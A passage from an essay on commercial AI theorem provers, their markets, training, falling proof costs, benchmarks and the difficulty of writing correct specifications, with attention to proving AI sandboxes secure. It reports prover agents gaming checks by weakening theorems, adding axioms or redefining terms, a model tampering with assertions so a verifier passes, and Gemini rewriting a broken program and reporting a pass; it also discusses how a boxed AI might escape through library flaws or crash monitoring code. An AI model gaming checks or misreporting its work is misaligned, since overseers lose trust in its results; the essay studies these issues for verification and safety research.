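The redundancy argument also needs somebody to apply commercial provers to safety problems without safety money. That depends on who the customers are.

So far, the people who pay for AI provers are mostly those who lose money when software fails. Sequent's first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2021 Charles Cooper, now Sequent's chief executive, accidentally introduced a flaw into the compiler for Vyper, a language for writing smart contracts, which are programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. In July 2023 attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, then offered to help prove the compiler correct, and this work grew into Sequent. According to Dina, engineers state a rule in plain language, an AI searches for a proof,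 and a proof checker called HOL4 accepts or rejects it. For one type of Curve's pools, Sequent has proved that no user can take more than a set amount from depositors, whatever actions the user takes and in whatever order. Sequent's initial market is smart contracts of this kind, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026).

AI prover companies often name finance as a market. Axiom has said it will sell to hedge funds and quantitative traders, and Silverman's *Logos Research plans to make AI reasoning trustworthy in high-stakes environments* lists algorithmic trading first among the uses of that company's product. Harmonic is also pursuing chip design. In October 2026 it said that Aristotle could now verify C software and Verilog chip designs, and Inc. Russia reports that chip makers are already testing it, including Nvidia, which is also an investor. According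 to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a US fusion laboratory credited Aristotle with recreating some of the code that controls its reactor. Aristotle took four hours, working from a single paper and a 254-word prompt. That is impressive, but 254 words is short for a specification of what reactor software must never do.

Some of the other markets are closer to safety. In Pebblebed's *Logical Intelligence*, an investor in the company of that name says it offers proofs of safety and correctness for critical systems. Midas lists defence, biotechnology, hardware, finance, and the infrastructure under AI and cloud services. Pramaana Labs wants to prove that an answer follows a clinical protocol, which would protect patients as well as the hospital. But its investors are paying to formalize rules that legislatures and medical bodies have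 already debated and written, and no comparable rulebook exists for harm from AI systems.

### Dougherty's claim and his forecast

In autumn 2025 Dougherty wrote that venture money for formal methods would not produce AI security "by default", and that people who care about AI security would have to direct the provers towards it. He uses "AI security" to mean boxing, which is keeping an AI system inside the computers and permissions its operators have given it. This is narrower than making software secure in general.

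He also thought that some or perhaps most of the mathematics startups were using 2025 for publicity so that they could sell software quality assurance in 2026. One company had firmly denied to him that it planned this, but he considered it an outlier and expected most of the others to turn to writing and checking programs. He offered to discuss terms for a bet on this.

The forecast has held up well. By January 2026 Harmonic was reporting a high score on a benchmark for verified code, and in October it announced its products for C and Verilog. When Axiom raised its $200 million in March, Hong called code verification "probably the next frontier" in a New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express as *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). SiliconANGLE had introduced Axiom as a mathematics company the previous October, but titled its report on the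 new round *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). Menlo Ventures, an investor, likewise argues that a proof can show that a program will never corrupt data or overflow its memory. Math, Inc. is best known for formalizing the sphere-packing theorem, but Hack VC says its business is proofs "wherever software must not fail".

The forecast was fairly safe, though. When Harmonic announced its Series B in July 2025, a partner at the lead investor was already talking about applications to software. And "turn" is a little too strong, because the companies have added software without giving up mathematics. In May 2026, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* covered Axiom's mathematical results. In November, Axiom announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic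 geometry, into some 16 million lines of checked code. Even there, the company has software in mind, because it wants a verified foundation that AI agents can use to write programs, as Mehta explains in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

None of this settles the claim about AI security, because a company can move from mathematics to software without ever proving anything about a boxed AI. Dougherty made the same distinction in early 2026. He proposed assuming that progress in verified software would not extend to AI security by default, and invited readers to prove him wrong.

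### Does demand for secure software do the job anyway?

There is a decent case that company funding for AI theorem proving also supports provable safety. AI systems now find and exploit software flaws very quickly, so everyone who runs software has a reason to want fewer of them. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes startups and large laboratories responding to this threat by turning the techniques that solved mathematical problems into tools for removing bugs. Proofs are also getting cheap enough for software that earns little. Inc. Russia reports that a university researcher and her colleagues built an AI tool that verified the Signal messenger's protocol in half a day for less than $500, where a similar task had taken three specialists five months.

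General security helps with boxing too. An AI system that tries to escape has to exploit a flaw, which may well be in an ordinary library that the operating system uses. Proving that library free of memory errors closes that route to the AI as well as to human attackers. On this view, it hardly matters that Curve and the hedge funds have no interest in AI safety, since their money improves provers that other people use on shared software.

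The work by Anthropic and Theorem is the best evidence for this. Nobody was going to earn much by selling proofs to the volunteers who maintain open-source libraries, yet the project covered 239 entry points in 123 such libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Kim notes that the results assume a model of how Linux behaves and apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use. The project also had some safety money behind it, through Theorem's investors. Sequent has some too, as does &Truth by its own account, which plans to release its foundational libraries as open source. But Harmonic and Axiom have most of the money, and their named investors are mainly ordinary venture firms.

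Companies that want secure software also don't necessarily want proofs yet. According to Inc. Russia, large technology companies are adopting formal verification cautiously because it is slow and expensive. Apple has used it on a cryptographic library, but its engineers have to update that code conservatively because the audits take so long. AI should reduce this problem, but companies that are happy with testing and quick repairs may stick with them.

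So provers are used on useful software without a grant, and the premise is partly true. The premise looks weakest for proofs about boxing, such as a proof that a model's output can leave a machine only through a monitored channel. A project of roughly this kind, a minimal system for running a language model on the seL4 kernel, delighted Dougherty in early 2026. None of the companies above presents such work as its main market, although Midas lists AI infrastructure. A laboratory could order a proof about its own sandbox, much as Curve ordered one about its pools, and it has some reason to. But Curve became a customer after attackers had used a bug to drain its pools, and a proof about a boxed AI would have to come before any such failure.

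## Whether commercial provers can do the proofs that safety work needs

Suppose a safety researcher wants a proof about a sandbox for an AI system and has the money to pay for it. The redundancy argument works only if a commercial prover could find the proof and the researcher would be allowed to use that prover. The evidence about provers' ability is unusually clear because a proof checker determines whether each attempt succeeded, but it goes out of date within months.

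### How an AI prover learns

The best-documented training method is that of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. The method works like a one-player game. The position is Lean's current state, meaning the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that transforms the goals. Lean either carries out the tactic and returns the new state, or rejects it.

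Euclid's theorem, for example, is that for every number n there is a larger prime. A good first tactic for proving it is to let p be the smallest factor of n! + 1 other than 1. Two goals then remain, to prove that p is prime and that p is larger than n.

Each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof with ten tactics in a row scores −10, and training steers AlphaProof toward short proofs. When a goal splits, the score is that of the longer branch. If one of Euclid's two goals takes three more tactics and the other takes five, the position scores −5, not −8.

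A neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics for the current proof state and estimates how much of the proof remains. A search program tries those tactics in Lean and mostly explores the branches that the network rates highest.

AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate people from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a human chose. Most of its skill came from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof attempted problems, Lean accepted or rejected the results, and the network adjusted towards the tactics that had worked. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

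Reinforcement learning needs far more problems than people have ever written in Lean, so DeepMind used autoformalization to turn about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even a wrong translation was useful, because AlphaProof could practise by proving or disproving it. But the reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the proof or disproof, so nothing in this process taught AlphaProof to notice when a statement differs from what somebody meant.

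For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variants and trained on those before trying again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry after days of computing. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver-medal score.

### Provers in late 2026

Two years later, several systems have reportedly produced formal proofs of all six problems from the 2026 olympiad. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, EasyProver, which was built mostly at Amazon Web Services. EasyProver also proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American undergraduate competition.

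EasyProver is a harness, meaning software that gives an existing model tools and organizes its work. It runs Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with no extra training. An agent that gets stuck can give part of the proof to another agent, which starts with an empty memory, may fail dozens of times, and reports back only what it proved. The hardest proofs used more than 300 of these additional agents. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that Fable 5 may have seen informal solutions to some of the competition problems during training, but it still had to produce proofs that Lean accepts.

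An agent that can edit files can cheat, for instance by weakening the theorem or adding an axiom. EasyProver therefore freezes the statement and runs comparator, the tool from Lean's procedure for suspicious proofs. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, describes a subtler way to cheat. If an agent redefines "greatest element of a set" to mean "element of a set", the theorem looks the same but is much easier to prove. Lwin's harness blocks this and has a second agent review each proof. With Claude Opus 5, the harness proved all 672 PutnamBench problems for an average of $4.72 each.

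### How far the cost of proof has fallen

The seL4 kernel is the usual benchmark for how much work formal verification used to take. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years. Kleppmann calculates that each line of code required half a person-day of work and 23 lines of proof.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal model found the argument in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI sells, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

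The next day John D. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, asked how long people would have needed for the Lean part. He started from an estimate of 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. He then supposed that a research paper takes 20 times as much effort per page, and OpenAI's paper has 166 pages:

40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 person-hours.

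The 132,800 hours can't be compared directly with the 17, because the first figure measures labour and the second measures elapsed time, during which any number of copies of Astra may have been working. (The search for the original argument used about 10,000 agents at once.) The apparent drop of almost four orders of magnitude, which Cook calls revolutionary, also depends on a guess that a research page is 20 times as hard as a textbook page. One of Cook's readers put the computing bill for the Lean part at $1 million to $2 million, or roughly the cost of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. That estimate has no source either. If it is right, the cost fell by a factor of about 13, or about 3 if a research page is only five times as hard as a textbook page.

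The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can rerun the Lean check themselves, because OpenAI put the files in a public repository. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but still wrote "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". According to The Rundown AI, neither independent acceptance nor recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which posed the problem, had been established as of 9 September.

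Rerunning the check is easy, but somebody also has to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the Clay Institute's problem and that the proof uses no axioms from compiled code. The bug behind the bogus Fermat proof that Trail of Bits published that same week affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Anyone who distrusts the standard kernel can use another, and Lean (2026) lists three independent ones, two written in Rust and one in Lean.

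The cost of proving ordinary programs correct is a better guide to what a safety researcher would pay. VeriContest contains 1,007 competition programs written in Rust, each with an expert-reviewed specification. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. A second run tried a cheaper model first on each theorem, which cut the recorded cost to $643.

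One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. Opus 5.5 proved it correct in about two minutes, using some 150 lines of Lean. At seL4's rate, a person would have needed more than a week to prove a 15-line function correct. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the lines of a kernel depend on each other in ways that the lines of a puzzle solution don't, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

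Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, a company that sells verification, so the company was testing its own product. Lean's kernel checked the proofs, which mostly settles the worry about bias. The translated specifications are less certain to be correct. Tests confirmed 658 of them and reviewers examined another 211, but nobody individually checked the remaining 138.

### From mathematics to software

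Investors have mostly paid for provers that do mathematics, and in early 2026 there was good reason to doubt that this skill would carry over to the proofs that safety work needs. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 real Lean projects, including compilers, type systems and cryptographic circuits, with their proofs removed. Competition problems use only concepts from Lean's shared libraries, but the average VeriSoftBench theorem depends, directly or through other definitions, on about 38 definitions and lemmas that exist only in its own project, so a prover can't have learned them from mathematics.

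Each general-purpose model had eight tries at every theorem, with three rounds of repairs. Gemini 3 Pro did best, proving 41.0% of the theorems when given only the relevant parts of the project and 34.8% when given as much of the project as would fit. Goedel-Prover-V2, a prover specialised in Lean mathematics, proved 5.6% and 5.2%. In the second setting, Gemini proved about 44% of the theorems from ordinary projects but only 11% of those from the two largest, which were far too big to fit in full.

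Harmonic's prover Aristotle needs a particular version of Mathlib, so Xin and colleagues tested it on only 100 of the theorems. It proved 69, and Gemini proved 65. By October, Lwin found that Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's ordinary coding tool with no add-ons for proofs, could prove 99 of the same 100 for $101 in total. At a higher effort setting, it could prove all 100 for $135.

These 100 are the easier part of the benchmark because the prover sees the lemmas that come before the theorem in its file. Without those lemmas, Gemini's score fell from 65% to 41%. Lwin did not run the full 500. A stricter rule that rejects any proof relying on an unproved placeholder or compiled code anywhere in the project reduces the 100 to 89. Still, these scores would have been remarkable a year earlier.

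Other benchmarks of verified code show the same jump:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier score | Late 2026 | Late result from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 small programs | 4.9% at its release, 84.7% later in 2025 | 100% | Ganguly and colleagues |
| CLEVER | 161 small programs | 54.0% | 79.0% of the 143 that run in current Lean | Ganguly and colleagues |
| NTP4VC | 600 conditions from industrial verification | 3.0% | 99.5% | Ganguly and colleagues |
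| VeriContest | 1,007 competition programs | 13.95% | 100% | Serbanuta and colleagues |
| VeriSoftBench | 100-theorem subset | 69% | 100% | Lwin |

The columns are only roughly comparable, since the early tests often allowed a single attempt and the late ones let agents work for a long time. The earlier VeriContest score was also measured with a different verification tool, Verus. When Serbanuta and colleagues tried Opus 5.5 with Verus on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it solved all but one, so better models probably explain most of the gain on VeriContest.

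CLEVER's lower score may partly reflect the benchmark. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) excluded CLEVER from its tests because of the benchmark's specifications. VERINA has problems too. The perfect score there counts tasks that the prover "resolved", either by proving the theorem or by proving it false. In 2025, Harmonic had resolved 183 of the 189 tasks, but had proved the theorem in only 160 of them. In the other 23, about one task in eight, the program did not do what the specification said. A prover that finds such mismatches is very useful to a safety researcher, but it can't detect when a program satisfies a specification that doesn't describe what people wanted.

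Provers had nearly exhausted the old benchmarks, so Ganguly and colleagues made a harder one, AEGIS, from Rust solutions to programming puzzles. The Lean versions keep the awkward features of real code, such as numbers that overflow and loops that might never stop. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of about 2,000 theorems and proved 52.7% of them. It proved 84.1% of the theorems about edge cases, but only 31.0% of those that state a full contract for the program.

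This is hard to reconcile with the perfect score on VeriContest, which also consists of Rust puzzle solutions translated into Lean with the same kind of tool. The time limit explains at most some of the gap, since the typical VeriContest proof took under four minutes. A more likely reason is that every VeriContest program came with a known proof, so its specification was certain to be provable, whereas AI agents wrote the AEGIS specifications, and some of the unproved ones may be false. Another possible reason is that Opus 5.5 is a newer model than Fable 5. Until somebody runs both systems on the same theorems, a fair guess is that commercial provers can handle nearly any small program with a sound specification and are less reliable otherwise.

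So it is mainly general-purpose models whose proving skill has carried over to software. Xin and colleagues could not tell why Goedel-Prover-V2 did so badly. Its size or its limited number of attempts may explain the result as much as its training on mathematics does. But a safety funder who paid for a specialised prover in 2025 would now have a weaker tool than a coding assistant that anyone can rent.

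### A verified library under attack

A benchmark task is a single theorem or a short program. The verified compression library lean-zip is much larger, and there has been a determined attempt to break it.

The Lean project says that the AI converted the C library zlib "autonomously" and that the result passed zlib's test suite. But an expert was involved. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) lists Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, as the author of the converted library, and counts about 660 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool between 19 February and 22 April 2026. Two months is still very quick for a library of this kind.

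*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the attack. The tester first removed every theorem and all the documentation, so the attacking agent, a copy of Claude, didn't know that anyone had verified the code and had no reason to give up early. The agent ran 16 programs in parallel for about 19 hours, feeding the library damaged and random files, and wrote 48 more files by hand to imitate known attacks on zlib. It found four inputs that caused crashes, and these led to the two bugs, both outside the verified code.

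The archive reader in lean-zip crashed because it didn't check the compressed size recorded in an archive. A file of 156 bytes could list a compressed size of several exabytes, and the program would try to allocate that much memory and crash. The standard unzip program first compares the recorded size with the actual size of the file.

The memory fault in the Lean runtime came from an overflow. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but a 64-bit number starts again from zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and lets the program write far more. Attackers use this kind of fault to take control of computers. Every version of Lean up to that time had the fault.

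The agent, which still had no information about the proofs, described lean-zip as one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed. Some of that safety comes from Lean itself, which normally prevents a program from reading outside an array even without a proof. The attack mainly targeted memory errors and crashes, so it was a weaker test of whether the compression is correct, which is what the theorems cover.

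CompCert, the verified C compiler, had a similar record. Researchers who tested it with random programs in 2011 found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

The archive bug is the more instructive one for safety researchers. AI agents in sandboxes often unpack files, and a crash in the unpacking code could interfere with whatever is monitoring the agent. The model that proved the compression correct could very likely also have proved that the archive code checks sizes, but nobody had asked it to.

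### Proofs that provers rarely practise

The benchmarks consist mostly of olympiad problems, short programs and compiler theory. Many systems that safety researchers care about act in the physical world, and proofs about them involve chance, continuously changing quantities, or neural networks that make decisions. Provers get little training on such proofs because they can train only on what someone has already written in a formal language. Hubert and colleagues, for example, left olympiad geometry out of AlphaProof's Lean benchmark because of gaps in Mathlib. AEGIS leaves out programs that keep state between calls, which nearly every controller does.

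Little practice doesn't mean no ability. The 100 VeriSoftBench theorems include some about probabilistic programs, and the best agents proved them along with the rest. The Navier–Stokes proof is about continuous motion from beginning to end. Lwin's harness, with GPT-6 Astra, also wrote a verified procedure for quantifier elimination over the real numbers, in about 1,500 lines of Lean. Such a procedure removes "for every" and "there exists" from statements about polynomials. For the water tank, it could start from

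for all a and b between 0 and r, T + a + b ≤ 2

and return T + 2r ≤ 2, the condition on the threshold that the controller needs. These are a handful of successes, though, and there is no score over hundreds of such problems.

Neural controllers are probably the hardest case. Suppose a small network with 50 switching units operates the tank's valve, with no verified program to overrule it. Each unit is either on or off, so the network can behave in up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different ways, and a naive proof would treat each as a separate case. Specialised tools for neural network verification use fast arithmetic to rule out many cases at once. The quick way to do that much arithmetic inside Lean is to run compiled code and accept its answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits exploited this feature, and Serbanuta and colleagues reject any proof that uses it. Even with a better prover, somebody would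 still have to build a tool whose output Lean can check with little computation.

There is some case for spending safety money on a benchmark here, but not on a new prover. AEGIS shows that proof tasks can be produced cheaply, since its agents wrote 11,533 candidate specifications without any expert labelling. When a prover settles one, it produces a proof or disproof, so a laboratory could also use the tasks to reward a prover in training. A charity could publish a few thousand theorems about noisy sensors, random failures and small neural controllers in the same way. Laboratories like to report high scores, and if they trained on the collection, the charity would get better provers while paying only for the benchmark.

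### Who can use the strongest provers

Most of the results from late 2026 used commercially available models. Serbanuta and colleagues compared nine of them on ten VeriContest theorems. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten at about $0.40 each. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, also proved all ten, at about $0.50 each on its second-lowest effort setting. Claude Fable 5.1 cost between $3.59 and $7.97, depending on the setting. The older Haiku 4.5 proved none. At the main run's average of $1.35, a $10,000 grant would buy about 7,400 proofs of this size, which is more than most safety groups could write specifications for.

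Frontier research is less accessible. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, which would cost $1.3 million at an assumed $10 per million tokens. The model that found the argument was also not available to the public. But safety researchers seldom need to settle famous open problems. They usually need to turn a fairly dull argument into a checked proof, and OpenAI used Astra for that part of the Navier–Stokes work.

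Renting has other drawbacks. The researcher has to send the code to the provider, which is awkward if the code is a sandbox belonging to one of the provider's rivals. The provider can withdraw or change a model during a project. A filter meant to stop hackers might block questions about how an AI could escape from a sandbox, even when the researcher is trying to prove that it can't. A licence may forbid customers to train other models on the prover's output, which would stop a charity from using proofs it bought to build an open prover.

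Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run the models on their own machines, avoid most of these problems. In February 2026 the open-weight option was Goedel-Prover-V2, which scored 5% on VeriSoftBench. In November, *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.2 proved 84.0% of the VeriSoftBench tasks it was given when it could use supporting theorems written by the projects' own developers. With a library that AI agents had built from earlier proofs in place of those theorems, it proved 81.0%.

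The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but an open model in November was apparently well ahead of the best closed model that Xin and colleagues had tested in February. If the lag stays that short, a safety group without access to the newest model will be less than a year behind. The model is also needed only to find a proof, which anyone can then check with Lean, which is free.

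## Specification: who decides and pays for what gets proved

A proof about a small program can now cost about a dollar if someone has already specified exactly what the program must do. A proof checker can't check whether that specification is the right one, because the intention behind it isn't part of the checker's input.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate the problem with sorting. Somebody wants a program that sorts a list, and writes this specification:

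the output is in ascending order.

In symbols, if y is the output, then yᵢ ≤ yⱼ whenever i < j. A program that turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3] satisfies this, but so does one that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two items that could be in the wrong order. A prover could easily prove that the second program meets this specification.

The specification lacks any link between output and input. Let x be the input, and write count(v, x) for the number of times that v occurs in x. The missing condition is that

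count(v, y) = count(v, x) for every value v.

For the input [3, 1, 2], this rules out the empty list, in which 3 occurs zero times instead of once. It also rules out [1, 2], which loses an item, and [1, 2, 3, 3], which gains one. The counting is necessary because a program that only had to keep the same set of values could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. With both ascending order and equal counts required, every list of numbers has exactly one correct output.

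Even then, the specification may not capture what the user wants. If the program sorts patients by urgency, the specification allows any order among equally urgent patients, but the hospital probably wants whoever arrived earlier to stay ahead. And if the specification covers only runs that finish, a program that loops forever satisfies it. An engineer who translates Python programs into Lean can make the same mistake by proving that the translation is faithful on the assumption that every program terminates.

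### Eliciting, writing and validating

Anyone who needs a specification has to find out what people want, including wishes that nobody has put into words. They then have to write it in a formal language and validate the result, which means checking it against what people wanted. Software engineers have distinguished validation from verification at least since 1984, when Barry Boehm described verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product.

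In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026), a researcher at Microsoft, argues that these tasks, not code generation, are now the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software. He uses "intent formalization" to mean automatically translating what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. In one of his examples, a user asks to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number gone. A human programmer could ask which one, whereas a language model typically picks the more common reading.

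He describes a range of specifications, which differ in how much behaviour they cover:

- Tests give the right output for particular inputs, for example that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4].
- Code contracts are conditions that a program checks as it runs, for example that every number in the output occurred exactly once in the input.
- Logical contracts are conditions on all possible inputs, written in languages such as Dafny, F* or Verus. A verifier proves them without running the program.
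- Domain-specific languages are notations for one kind of task, in which a specification is complete enough for a compiler to generate a correct program from it.

Most users don't need the most complete kinds of specification. A few tests can prevent many mistakes if they cover the inputs where people's readings of a request differ. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to build, finds such inputs by generating several programs and looking for cases where their outputs differ. It then prompts the user to say which outputs are right. If the request is for the shared elements of two lists, for example, the prompt might be whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" wants each element once, which they may never have thought to mention. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared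 with 40% without it.

A safety guarantee usually needs a logical contract or something more complete, since tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. It also needs someone who can judge whether the specification is correct, and Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". This works well when the user is a developer who wants a list function, but it is much less clear who the user is when the specification concerns harm to the public.

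### How well AI agents write specifications

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI agents write specifications. They asked agents to turn the descriptions of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, into specifications for Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. Each specification had a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each valid input.

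To score the results, Agarwal and colleagues could have paid experts to write a reference specification for every problem, but that is expensive. They could also have asked a language model for its opinion, which is unreliable. Instead, they extended a feature of Verus that turns specifications into ordinary programs, so that they could run each one on concrete cases and see what it accepted. Their simplest illustration is the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting positions from zero and answering −1 if the number is absent:

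| Case | Example | A faithful specification | Mistake that the case exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Accepts it | The precondition forbids repeated numbers |
| Invalid input | [3, 2, 3] | Rejects it | The precondition omits sorting |
| Correct output | −1, when searching the first list for 24 | Accepts it | The postcondition makes no allowance for absent numbers |
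| Wrong output | 3, when searching the first list for 20 | Rejects it | The postcondition accepts any position of 20, not just the first |

Codeforces' official tests supply valid inputs and correct outputs. The invalid inputs and wrong outputs come mostly from "hacks", in which contestants try to break each other's programs with awkward inputs. A faithful precondition should reject any hack that the site rejected as invalid, and a faithful postcondition should reject any wrong answer that the attacked program gave to a valid hack. Problems had 234 cases on average, and a specification passed only if it was right on every one.

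Each agent had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. It could run Verus and see three sample cases, none with an invalid input or a wrong output. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1) scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile.

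Without the cases that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6%, so about a quarter of the specifications that appeared successful were too weak. In one problem, the program had to pair up numbers that have no common factor. GPT-5.3 Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. In another, the program had to choose four sticks that form the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area, and the model's specification accepted any rectangle. A verifier would approve wrong programs under either specification.

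Other specifications were too strong. For one problem, Gemini wrote a postcondition so complicated that it rejected correct answers, while Opus 4.6 found a simpler one that worked. Some preconditions also left out a guarantee stated in the problem, such as that all but one of the given rectangles share a common point. If a correct program relies on that guarantee, nobody can prove the program correct when the precondition omits it.

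The agents often understood a problem well enough to solve it even when they specified it badly. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote bad specifications for 187 problems on which Agarwal and colleagues could also test its ordinary code, and its Python programs solved 153 of them. Its specifications also varied between attempts. In three runs over the whole benchmark, it succeeded at least once on 75.6% of the problems but every time on only 34.8%. Repeated attempts therefore help only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded.

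Newer models would presumably score higher. But the scoring works only because competition organizers knew which answers were right and contestants had spent years trying to break each other's programs. A team specifying what an AI agent must not do to strangers has no comparable set of known answers and past attacks to test its specification against.

### Checking a specification against what people meant

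When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed their tests. Amster and colleagues suggest that one cause is that a request to sort a list, for example, leads the model to check the specification for sorting and perhaps overlook what is missing.

The tool claimcheck uses one model to describe a specification in plain English without seeing the original request, and another to compare this description with the request. In one case, the request was to remove the first item of a list, but the description was "all elements except the last one", which made the mistake easy to spot.

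Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. They scored it by averaging the share of good specifications it approved and the share of bad ones it rejected. It scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the language, while a model that saw the request and the specification together scored between 79.6% and 84.0%. Giving that model the same hints as claimcheck's judge raised its score to between 83.0% and 88.9%. The method may matter less as models improve, because Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4% and 94.8% without it. The test was also fairly easy, because every specification was short and most of the planted errors in two of the languages stated the opposite of the request.

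The code can mislead a model too. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty C programs and the requirement each program was supposed to meet, without mentioning the faults. Each model wrote a faithful specification, which would make the verifier reject the program, for only about a quarter of the programs. With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier accepted 33 of the faulty programs, and for 27 of these the model had apparently described what the program did instead of what it should have done. The results may understate GPT-5.5's ability, because the researchers turned off its reasoning mode and couldn't classify many of its more complex specifications.

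Models sometimes also change the problem. *LiveFMBench* (2026) includes a case in which a model tampered with the assertions it was given and the verifier then passed the result. Verification engineers once gave an early version of Gemini a sorting program they had deliberately broken and asked it to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported a pass. People make such mistakes too. According to Amster and colleagues, the makers of a benchmark called vericoding reviewed their own specifications and found about a tenth of them too weak and a further sixth poorly translated from the task.

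### Specifications that customers pay for

Companies already spend money on all three tasks for their own software. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has perhaps the clearest example of elicitation. Its customers write policies that set who can access their data, and these policies get complicated enough to allow access that nobody intended. Few customers could write a formal specification of the access they want, but "the customer knows what's important", as an AWS speaker said in IT Brew's *How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes* (2025). According to *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, AWS's Access Analyzer therefore works out what access the policies allow and asks the customer which of it is intended.

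Customers can also write their own rules, such as a list of critical permissions that developers must never grant. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* explains that the service turns these rules into formulas, so customers don't need to know formal logic. AWS gives the example of security teams in finance and healthcare, who need to check access to credit card data and medical records.

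AWS also specifies its own systems, and the benefits go beyond security. After formally specifying one system, AWS found a bug, proved that no others of the same type remained, and became confident enough to ship updates every one to two months instead of every three to four.

Some smart contract customers pay explicitly for specifications. Certora, a verification company, has worked for years for Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service whose users vote on its spending. *Continuous Formal Verification*, a Certora proposal to Aave, lists correctness rules among the deliverables, written in both English and Certora's own formal language. In 2022, outsiders could also earn grants by writing specifications for Aave's token. According to Certora's *Formal Verification Report AAVE Token V3*, 19 people submitted 275 properties, of which 240 passed review and earned grants.

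Certora asked Aave for $1.5 million for a year's work from September 2023. For a later year, it quoted $2.39 million for a team of 4.5 people, about 32% below its list price of $780,000 per engineer. These fees cover proofs and manual reviews as well as specifications.

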